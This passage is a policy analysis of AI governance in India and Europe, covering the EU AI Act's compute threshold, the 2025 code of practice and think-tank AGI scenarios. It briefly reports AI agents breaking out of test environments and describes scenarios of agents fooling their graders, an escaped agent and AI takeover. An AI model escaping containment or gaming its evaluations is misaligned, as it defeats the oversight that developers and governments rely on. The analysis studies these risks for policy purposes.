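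Aneja admits that the methods are immature. She cites a review of 445 tests of language models, which found that only 16% used rigorous methods to compare the models and about half did not define the qualities, such as "reasoning", that they were meant to measure. She does not discuss the fact that testing whether a health assistant understands a rural dialect will not show whether the model behind it can help to design a virus. One institute could do both kinds of testing, but it would need different experts for each and would have to decide which to hire first.

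### Sovereignty without self-sufficiency

Like Aneja, other writers have given up on complete independence. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie article on India and the United Arab Emirates, concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most nations, though they need not depend on the United States or China. In Carnegie India's collection, Konark Bhandari recommends "strategic leverage" over a "sovereignty moonshot". India would look for bottlenecks in the chip supply chain, become good at something other countries need, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that in negotiations. Such leverage might have helped in June 2026, when having many customers did not, because a government that cut off India would have risked losing something in return.

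Nirupama Rao, a former foreign secretary, calls the goal "strategic agency". IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) quotes her definition, which includes the ability to "influence standards and make choices that others must take seriously". She wants India to have several partners instead of one, with European countries and Singapore for research and regulation and the Gulf states for capital and energy. Rao thinks AI may determine how power is distributed among states. In the terms of *India's AI Gambit*, she is concerned with national sovereignty. Even a country with great strategic agency could have no defence against an AI system that nobody controls, unless it used its influence to make other countries more careful.

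### The Safety Institute and the autumn of 2026

India's AI Safety Institute is the obvious place for such work. The technology ministry set it up in early 2025 as a network of universities, laboratories, start-ups and charities, which host "safety cells" that develop watermarks, risk scores and ways to explain a model's decisions. Waslekar and colleagues point out that the institute has no single site, relies partly on its partners' money and cannot enforce anything. They add that India has no institution equipped to study misaligned goals, unexpected abilities or recursive self-improvement.

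India's AI Safety Institute was still so little known on 1 October 2026 that the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. By then, AI agents at several foreign companies had broken out of test environments, and Indian newspapers were publishing many calls for more testing.

The most significant came from Ravindran, whose committee had listed "innovation over restraint" among its principles. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), he and Jayat Joshi defended the guidelines but called for independent inspectors, tiered rules on access and compulsory incident reports. They thought the argument over whether the agents had "gone rogue" missed a more important question of why a company had run so many of them in a system that couldn't contain them. Part of their answer was that investors had put up the money on a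 promise of AGI.

Ravindran's committee had wanted evidence of harm before regulation, and now there was some. But the harm was abroad and the victims could repair it, so it did not show how well waiting for evidence would work with a pathogen.

Specialists disagreed about which companies should face binding rules. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the company AiEnsured asked for a regulator with "actual teeth" that could delay the release of a frontier model. Padmanabhuni, who describes himself as a testing specialist, has a commercial interest in more tests. He also wanted tests for bias by caste, religion and accent, so here too one body could serve both camps. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, replied that India mostly deploys other people's models, so binding rules should apply to uses such as hiring, credit and insurance.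 He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models. His plan would protect Indians from bad decisions by AI but leave the safety of the underlying models to foreign governments.

Ajay Kumar found that unacceptable. His Business Standard column, *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), appeared on the eve of Gandhi's birthday and is named after the Indian principle of non-violence. He warned that humanity could face extinction within this decade and argued that two countries should not decide whether to take that risk. The column in effect combines the two kinds of sovereignty, since people everywhere would bear the consequences of superintelligence and most of their governments have no say in it. Kumar wants Indian rules that become stricter as a system's abilities grow, like the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. The IndiaAI Mission would pay for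 testing, and officials would have authority to act quickly, as they do when grounding an unsafe aircraft.

Thresholds based on capability would cover powerful models used in harmless jobs, which the guidelines leave out, and would exempt small Indian models. But India could apply them only to systems that someone wanted to sell or use there. The laboratory accidents of 2026 happened before release, when an Indian rule on deployment would not have applied, so Kumar's plan also depends on persuading Washington and Beijing. He doesn't propose a halt, because he thinks AI's advance is unlikely to stop.

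In late September, Business Standard reported that the Indian government saw no reason to slow down, because India was concentrating on applications and models suited to people's needs. Ministers did talk more about danger, however. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) cites a warning from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, and Kulkarni notes that the central bank had identified AI as a new operational risk. These are the extreme risks closest to harms that officials already handle. In early December, Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, had called for stronger national capabilities, reliable supply chains and trusted partners, which is much closer to Rao's programme than to Kumar's.

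## The EU AI Act and what European institutions expect of AI

The European Union already has some rules of the kind Ajay Kumar wanted for India, which become stricter as AI grows more capable. Most of the EU's AI Act treats AI as a product that may injure people or violate their rights. But during the negotiations, lawmakers added a chapter with extra duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and loss of control is one of the risks they had in mind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, also wants Europe to build such models itself. In its 2025 plans, the Commission predicts a leap towards AGI but hardly discusses what would follow.

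### AI as a product

The Commission proposed the law in 2021 and sorted AI systems by use. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or serves as a safety part in a lift is "high-risk". Its provider must manage the risks, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system and stop it. Most other AI carries few new duties or none.

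The EU regulates ordinary products such as toys in much the same way. A manufacturer states what the product is for and shows that it is safe for that purpose, and inspectors can take it off the market. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept this approach when they amended the Act in July 2026. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to protect people or property. It also lists the risks peculiar to AI that the high-risk rules address, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, outside attacks and a lack of transparency.

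The rules are written for a future with many separate AI products, each with a known purpose and a company responsible for it. That is a reasonable expectation for much of AI, and someone refused a loan because of a faulty program needs protection whether or not superintelligence arrives.

### Why lawmakers added a second layer

ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while the negotiations were under way. Its underlying model could write a poem, screen job applications or explain a software flaw, so its developer could not state its purpose in advance. A small company that built a recruitment tool on it would have had to answer for a model it could not inspect. The Council had started to draft rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but the release made them urgent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the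 chapter on these models to the Council and Parliament, not to the Commission's proposal.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules on general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct. France had a promising developer, Mistral, and did not want to burden it. The compromise in December gave all general-purpose models fairly light duties, mainly on documentation and copyright, and reserved heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". Developers of those models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

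The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This keeps small companies out of scope, but it is an odd way to define a danger, because a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Engineers usually estimate this total as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the text and four to work out how the parameter should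 change.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is just over the line. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, though nobody could tell the two models apart by using them.

The threshold becomes less reliable as developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. Suppose the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a year and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ in two years. The later model could do the same harm, but the Act would no longer automatically require its developer to notify the Commission.

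This had begun before the duties took effect. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A month later, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 set off a fall in American technology shares.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together, and none of that computation counts. When a developer distills a stronger model, the computation used to generate training text with it counts, but the much larger amount used to train the stronger model does not clearly count.

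The lawmakers expected some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on its test results, number of users and other evidence, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also change the figure, but it would have to decide whether the threshold is meant to identify frontier models or dangerous abilities. Cheaper chips will bring more ordinary models above 10²⁵, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to identify the frontier. More efficient training is a reason to lower it if the concern is dangerous abilities. Recital 111 of the Act attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities", which fits either purpose.

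The threshold has faults, but unlike tests of ability, it lets the law apply before a model is finished, because developers know roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts. It is more useful for flagging models early than for measuring how dangerous they are.

### Loss of control in the recitals

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties, give more detail about what the lawmakers feared. Recital 110 first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, threats to democracy and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It states that systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and that the model's autonomy and access to tools also affect it. It then adds the risks of unintended control problems when a model is not aligned with human intent, and of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training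 other models".

The phrase "training other models" is the closest the Act comes to mentioning recursive self-improvement. The Act does not describe an intelligence explosion, and it lists self-replication in the same long sentence as bias and disinformation.

Little of this language originated in the AI Act. The recital attributes the list to "international approaches". Its wording on self-replication matches the code of conduct the G7 published in October 2023, and its wording on control matches the declaration from Britain's AI summit a few days later. So the part of the EU law that most resembles the Anglo-American account was largely imported, though not simply imposed on Europe, since France, Germany and Italy belong to the G7 and the Commission took part in its work on AI.

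### The 2025 code of practice

A code of practice turned these warnings into procedures. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* came out on 10 July 2025. It applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

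The European code uses the usual definition of loss of control and lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and the pursuit of power among its possible causes. TC260's first framework had a similar list that also included self-awareness. More importantly, TC260's only measure against loss of control was emergency control in key sectors, whereas companies that sign the European code promise to look for the warning signs in the model itself.

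ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, explains that companies must also consider broader risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. They only have to identify and assess these risks where a particular model poses them, whereas they must always consider the four named risks. Fundamental rights are central to most of the AI Act, but in the code discrimination ranks below loss of control. European experts therefore ranked the dangers of the most capable models much as American and British researchers do.

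A company that follows the code identifies each risk, estimates how likely and severe it is, and decides whether it is acceptable. If not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. The weak point is that the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, though it has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A cautious developer and a reckless one could therefore both follow the procedure and reach different answers.

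The code is also voluntary, as the experts who led the drafting stressed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do. Signatories are not legally presumed to comply, as they would be if they followed an official technical standard. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

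### Armies and models that nobody sells

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs it. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states, so their governments were never likely to let the EU regulate it. If a system has both civilian and military uses, the Act still covers the civilian ones.

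The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (October 2025) reported an expectation that frontier models could "deliver strategic and military superiority". It promised secure computing centres to train models for defence and space. If that expectation is right, the AI Act's military exclusion leaves the most consequential use of frontier AI outside the EU's main AI law.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Such models can already be dangerous, but the lawmakers were regulating a market. An American company that kept its most dangerous systems for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would have very few obligations in Europe, at least until it wanted to sell the model or something built on it. The code calls for its signatories to assess risks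 throughout a model's life, including during development, but this covers only models meant for the European market.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act was supposed to apply in full by August 2027, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules, so it will now take until August 2028. Rules for uses such as recruitment and credit moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

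Parliament and the Council explained that companies could not reasonably comply without technical standards and national supervisors, and both were late. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The lawmakers said people would be as well protected as before. That may be true once the rules apply, but they will not protect a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in early 2027.

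Others wanted lawmakers to cut more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, they mostly give the EU more time. If the requirements are too heavy, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

The lawmakers also added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Like the Indian government with deepfakes, they moved fastest on a harm that already had many victims. They gave the AI Office more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

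They left the duties for the most capable models in place. Those duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers of newly released models. The EU could therefore act against a developer that ignored the risk of losing control of its model before it could enforce its rules on recruitment software, even though the law had covered recruitment software from the start and loss of control was added late. This order came about because standards were missing, so it doesn't show that European governments had come to fear runaway AI more than biased hiring.

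### The Commission's plans for AGI

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (April 2025), the European Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring "a leap in capabilities" towards AGI that matches human capabilities on complex and varied tasks. Chinese and Indian government plans do not make such a forecast. The Commission gives no date and mentions no danger in that passage. It uses the forecast to argue for building "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and soon afterwards cites AGI again as a reason to help European companies raise capital.

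The Commission wanted to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. At the time, Europe's best public AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced AI chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the training speed of a good 2022 Nvidia chip, a gigafactory could reach the Act's threshold in about three days. The Commission is therefore planning to help European companies make many of the models that its own AI Office supervises as a systemic risk. These roles are compatible, since governments also license nuclear power stations, but one would expect the plan to cover safety at these sites in more detail.

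Some of the plan's technical ambitions look careless. The Commission says the gigafactories will train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". By the usual formula, training a model with 100 trillion parameters on the same 17 trillion tokens as before would require about 10²⁸ operations, which would take a gigafactory eight years. Faster chips or a design that used only a small share of the parameters at once would shorten this, but a model of that size would normally need far more text, which would lengthen it.

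Six months later, the European Commission turned to adoption in the Apply AI Strategy. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI in 2024. The Commission wants companies and public bodies to follow an "AI first" policy, in which they consider AI whenever they face a problem, and prefers that they use European products. It offers about €1 billion for AI in fields from cancer screening and robotics to farming and public administration. Much of this resembles China's AI Plus plan, although the Commission worries more about copyright and sets no target comparable to China's 90% use by 2030.

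The Commission still pursued frontier AI, however. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, announced EU-wide competitions to develop frontier models. The Commission justifies both plans mainly as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on others. Europeans rely heavily on data centres that foreign companies control. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform quotes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as saying in September 2025 that "a European AI is crucial for our independence".

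### The dispute over von der Leyen's forecast

Von der Leyen (2025) had given a more precise forecast on 20 May 2025, in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year." In the text published by EACCNY, a European-American chamber of commerce, she used AI as her example of a surprise to argue for a more flexible budget, because officials had allocated 90% of the current one in advance.

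On 10 November, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published an open letter asking the European Commission President to withdraw her statement about AI. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 initial signatories. More than 200 had signed a week later. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that they also wanted her to examine companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence.

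The signatories' best argument concerned von der Leyen's sources. After a lengthy request for documents, the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) quotes the letter, which calls these "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". The signatories thought she had damaged Europe's scientific credibility and fed a speculative bubble by repeating them.

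Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane, gave further reasons in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). They object to the forecast of AGI in the AI Continent plan and to the "AI first" policy, which they think pushes AI on people regardless of its merit. They point out that data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, while the Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. They also note that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, even though it advocates independence.

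The critics were right about the sources but too confident about the forecast. Statements by three executives who sell AI or its chips are a poor basis for public policy, and the Commission could have asked researchers with less to gain. "Approach human reasoning" is vague, but in 2026 AI systems came to match or beat experts at much of mathematics and programming, so von der Leyen's remark now looks more defensible than the demand that she retract it. Whether the data centres justify their electricity bill is a separate question. They may be worth their cost if AI is as useful as the Commission hopes, but the Commission would still have to show this.

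### France after its AI commission

In March 2024 a commission advising the French government, led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, recommended that France invest about €5 billion a year in AI for five years. It expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth, and warned against excessive pessimism and optimism. Its members included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. Both have dismissed fears of runaway AI, and both worked for companies that stood to benefit from light regulation.

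The commission's report is now mainly of historical interest, but later policies kept its emphasis on investment and use. At the Paris summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI, much of it from the Emirates and Canada. In July 2025, the French government said it wanted all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized ones and half of the very smallest to use AI by 2030. That November, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules.

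France has also set up a national institute to evaluate AI and study its security, so its officials do not ignore the risks of advanced AI. But the institute coordinates existing public bodies and has no power to regulate. French policy puts sovereignty and adoption first, and officials worry mainly that France might have to buy powerful AI from abroad.

### If AGI arrived elsewhere

The Commission expected the next generation of models to move towards AGI. But a year after the AI Continent plan, The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reported that Europe had 19 of the smaller AI factories and that the gigafactories were still at the planning stage. If the Commission's forecast is right, the first AGI will probably be American or Chinese, and the Commission's plans do not cover what the EU would do then.

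Europe might need to bargain for access to AI, support people who lost their jobs, or defend itself against a country with far better AI. The Apply AI Strategy offers training and an observatory to monitor AI's effects, which would be useful if change came gradually. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but that would not stop the model from running in another country. It also would not help Europeans if a foreign government had already cut them off, as the American export controls of June 2026 briefly did to users outside the United States.

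An investment plan is meant to attract money, so there is little reason for it to discuss the possibility that Europe will lose. The Commission also lacks the authority to plan for much of this, because member states mostly control taxes, welfare and armies. Think-tank researchers have called for an official report on preparing for AGI, but writing one would require national governments to say in advance what they would give up and to whom.

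## European think-tank scenarios for AGI

The researchers who called for an official European report on AGI work mostly at RAND, which has a European arm, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and that Europe isn't ready. CFG had already published five scenarios for advanced AI, and in 2026 it used them to choose twenty policies. These texts are closer to the Anglo-American account than anything the Commission has written, though they give Europe a much larger role.

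### The 2030–2040 window

Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at "most economically useful cognitive work". Physical work doesn't count, so a system that can't fold laundry could still qualify. They describe a possible order of milestones, in which AI matches people at AI research, then at other science, then at cognitive work in general and finally at physical work. AI learns fastest where results are easy to check, so AI research might come early. Experts with different milestones in mind could disagree for years about whether AGI has arrived.

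Negele and colleagues chose the window of 2030 to 2040 by judgement, not with a model. They call it plausible, but say they don't consider AGI likely on any particular date. They reviewed existing forecasts, whose predicted dates had moved much closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by late 2024 it was 2031. Negele and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI, which combined forecasts of AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts based on people's judgement gave a 25% chance of such AI by 2030 and 57% by 2050, so the chance of it arriving between 2030 and 2040 was at most 32%. Forecasts from explicit models gave 8% by 2030 and 27% by 2050.

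They report that "effective" computing power has grown roughly 15-fold a year. This combines about fivefold annual growth in the computation used to train leading models with improvements in algorithms, which halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. They then considered whether shortages of data, electricity, money or new ideas could stand in the way, and found none that clearly rules out AGI soon. That finding keeps an early date possible, but doesn't show how much progress is still needed.

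The report was reposted on a preprint server in May 2026 with the same content, so its evidence ends in November 2025. Later events favour the early part of its window. Its best mathematical example was a gold medal at a school olympiad, but in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The report also cites a trend in which the length of software task that AI can finish with a 50% success rate doubles every seven months, reaching month-long tasks by 2031. By late 2026 agents often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day. At the trend's pace, they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2029, since going from a working day of 8 hours to a working month of about 170 takes 4.4 doublings, or 31 months. Anthropic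 estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

The strongest evidence against AGI arriving soon comes from tests of AI on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of employees on any task. By the paper's definition, AGI had probably not arrived.

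Their forecast for computing power has held up less well. They quote experts who were confident that training runs would reach 10²⁹ operations before 2030. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent progress. Progress through algorithms could help Europe, which is short of chips, but only if its developers can discover or obtain the algorithms, which leading companies keep secret.

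### How far behind Europe is

Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China. The data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresent government machines. Since Europe relies heavily on public supercomputers, its true share could well be lower. EU start-ups received about 6% of global AI venture funding in the first half of 2024, and in 2023 European industry paid 158% more for electricity than American industry did.

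One European think-tank estimate, based mainly on one company, Mistral, puts the best European models 6–12 months behind the American and Chinese leaders. Mistral's Magistral Medium scored 75.3% on a test of broad knowledge, while DeepSeek V3.1 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 88%. There is little sign that Europe has caught up since. In late 2026 the strongest public models were American. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranked a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among models that anyone can download, the kind for which Mistral became known.

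A constant lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a model twelve months behind can handle tasks about 30% as long as the leader's. If the doubling time falls to four months, a model with the same lag can handle tasks only one-eighth as long.

Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and American AI companies want access to 440 million European consumers. Negele and colleagues consider an extreme case in which Europe delays equipment deliveries to Taiwan's chip factories during a dispute with Washington, though they don't recommend it. This power is limited because ASML depends on American technology, Europe depends on American protection, and national governments still mostly control their own exports.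 Using ASML more aggressively against China would invite retaliation and could speed up Chinese efforts to replace its machines.

Their only formal recommendation is that the Commission President order an "AGI Preparedness Report". A politically prominent and technically credible author would lead a small team, finish within about six months and present the result to Europe's heads of government. The report would cover how to gain economically from AGI while staying sovereign, how to prepare institutions for rapid change, and how to keep the world stable. The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A year after its publication, the EU had fully carried out 43 of its 383 recommendations.

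The paper calls for another report, which seems an odd response to a possible emergency. Its reason is that large mistakes would be expensive, for example if Europe spent hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and the technology then changed. That is a good reason to study the largest investments before making them, but a weak one for delaying cheap steps such as hiring experts. The EU AI Office started with €46 million, less than half the initial funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, and could use more staff whatever the new strategy recommends.

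### Five scenarios and ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025) presents scenarios that CFG developed by consulting experts and using morphological analysis. In this method, researchers list the main uncertainties, give each several possible values and look for combinations that fit together. The two most important variables are whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario splits into two endings.

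| Scenario | Main assumption | Europe's position | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data run out and agents learn to fool their automatic graders | One company almost matches the leaders | Modest, useful AI for everyone; or a wave of hacking with open models |
| Big AI | A few American companies control capable agents | 12–18 months behind, despite new computing centres | Rapid growth with rising unemployment; or companies that can defy governments |
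| Diplomacy | An escaped AI agent frightens governments into cooperating | Hosts joint research on safety | Worldwide licensing of advanced AI; or a pause that starts to break down |
| Arms Race | Washington and Beijing treat AI as the key to military power | Caught between the two | War over Taiwan; or a tense balance of three blocs |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research | Gives up on a European champion and adopts foreign models | Abundance that people no longer really control; or a takeover by AI |

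The speed of progress and the number of developers, with two values each, give only four combinations, so something else must separate the scenarios. Arms Race and Diplomacy differ mainly in how governments react, which isn't on either axis. The two variables therefore don't determine the outcome, although the diagram could give the impression that they do.

At the start of Arms Race, the American and Chinese governments both believe that advanced AI will decide who is militarily superior, and neither can check what the other is training. In 2026 an American model finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The President secretly brings the three leading laboratories into a state project, and China merges its own AI companies and later steals American models. In 2027 Washington stops European companies from selling chip-making tools or even spare parts to China, without warning Brussels.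 The Commission President responds by publicly hinting at the secret American project. The United States then threatens to withdraw its AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements because their economies depend on those products.

In one scenario, China fears by 2028 that superhuman AI will give America an unbeatable advantage. It proposes a pause in military AI, which Washington refuses because nobody could verify it. In one ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear war, and both sides agree to suspend some military AI programmes. The EU and several neutral countries place auditors in data centres and chip factories. European officials then argue that they can't monitor technology they don't understand, and win permission to build their own advanced AI under joint American and Chinese supervision.

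Much of this resembles *AI 2027*, which appeared three months earlier. The European episodes are new, and the threat to withdraw AI products is the most believable of them, because Europe's dependence already gives Washington that power. The reward for mediation is harder to believe. In July, Washington considers verification too unreliable, yet soon afterwards the two rivals accept auditors whose independence both doubt. Fear of nuclear war might explain this change, but not why the rivals would let the auditors become a third AI power.

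In the Plateau scenario, AI progress levels off by the end of 2026, which has already proved wrong. Its warnings about hacking with open models could still come true with faster progress.

### How CFG chose twenty policies

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* looks for policies that would help in all five scenarios. Seven CFG staff members scored more than forty proposals for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario, then voted for their ten favourites. The twenty selected proposals include AI-based cyber defence, a common European capital market, fast permits for data centres, AI safety research, and a "CERN for AI", named after Europe's shared physics laboratory.

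Choosing only policies that work in every scenario could favour mild measures. Suppose policy A brings a benefit of 3 in all five scenarios, while policy B brings a benefit of 30 in Take-off but a loss of 2 in each of the other four. If *p* is the probability of Take-off, B's expected benefit is 30*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 3 when *p* is above about 16%. Someone who thought Take-off was more likely than that would choose B, but someone looking for policies that work in every scenario would reject it.

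CFG rates two of the twenty policies on its list, the capital market and a reform of taxes on labour, as very difficult, with low political feasibility. But most of the twenty would give Europe more resources, such as money, chips, skilled staff or research, and none would require a licence to train a frontier model or let anyone order a pause. CFG acknowledges that it left out some important policies because they suited only particular scenarios or faced prohibitive political barriers. Yet in the happier ending of Diplomacy, licences, inspections and a 25% tax on AI make the technology safe and spread its benefits. The list does include tools for verifying international agreements, which would make licensing easier later.

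CFG also warns against adopting only some of the policies on the list, because a missing one could undermine the rest. However, its staff scored each policy separately, without considering how the policies affect one another. A high score for the CERN for AI means little if the laboratory is useful only once new data centres exist.

CFG's advice to hire people who know the technology, and to pay them close to industry salaries, is easier to defend. It cites a 500-page Dutch government study of AI that took three and a half years to write and never mentioned large language models. CFG says the study came out three weeks before ChatGPT, but its footnote dates the Dutch original to November 2021, a year earlier. The proposed AGI Preparedness Report would also risk being outdated if it ran late.

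### Whether the scenarios are European

Both projects drew heavily on the network behind the Anglo-American account. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the scenarios, lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project among its advisers. All thirteen external advisers with a listed affiliation were at American, British or Canadian institutions, though one had previously been at the European Parliament. Negele and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as evidence that chip supply can keep up with demand. They also cite the forecasting group Samotsvety, which Lifland co-founded. Because these texts share sources, their agreement is weaker evidence for short timelines than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

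*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* has authors in Brussels and Tübingen as well as at Stanford, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge. RAND and CFG paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts, and CFG states that it refuses money that could compromise its independence. The core review of about 300 sources covered only publications in English, which would have excluded much of what French and German strategists write for their own governments.

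These scenarios add European concerns to an argument that began elsewhere. Besides loss of control and terrorism, they cover the risks that a few countries will make AGI while the rest depend on them, and that an ally might cut Europe off. They cite a Biden-era rule, since revoked, that would have restricted AI chip sales to 18 EU members. In "Silicon Blackmail", the darker ending of Big AI, three American companies threaten to leave Europe unless the EU weakens a data protection law, and the EU gives in.

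That ending seems to conflict with the claim that access to the European market gives the EU leverage, but both could be true at different times. The side that would lose less by ending the relationship is in the stronger position. A company that needs European sales to fund its next model has to take the EU's demands seriously. Once hospitals, banks and ministries can't function without that company's agents, a few weeks without service would hurt Europe more than the company. The EU would do better to settle the terms of access before it becomes that dependent.

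### Think tanks that begin with dependence

Other continental researchers worry about dependence on foreign technology without assuming that AGI is near. In *EuroStack* (2025), a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone propose that Europe build its own technology at every level, from chips and networks to cloud services and AI. They estimate the cost at about €300 billion over ten years and want public bodies to favour European suppliers. Their case doesn't depend on further progress in AI, because Europe already relies on foreign cloud companies.

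CFG is more selective. For cyber defence, it wants full European control of the most sensitive systems but would accept adapted foreign models for moderate risks and ordinary commercial ones for routine work. This approach is cheaper and more realistic for a continent with 5% of the computing capacity. But it leaves most European users vulnerable to having foreign models cut off, which is what Bria and her co-authors want to prevent.

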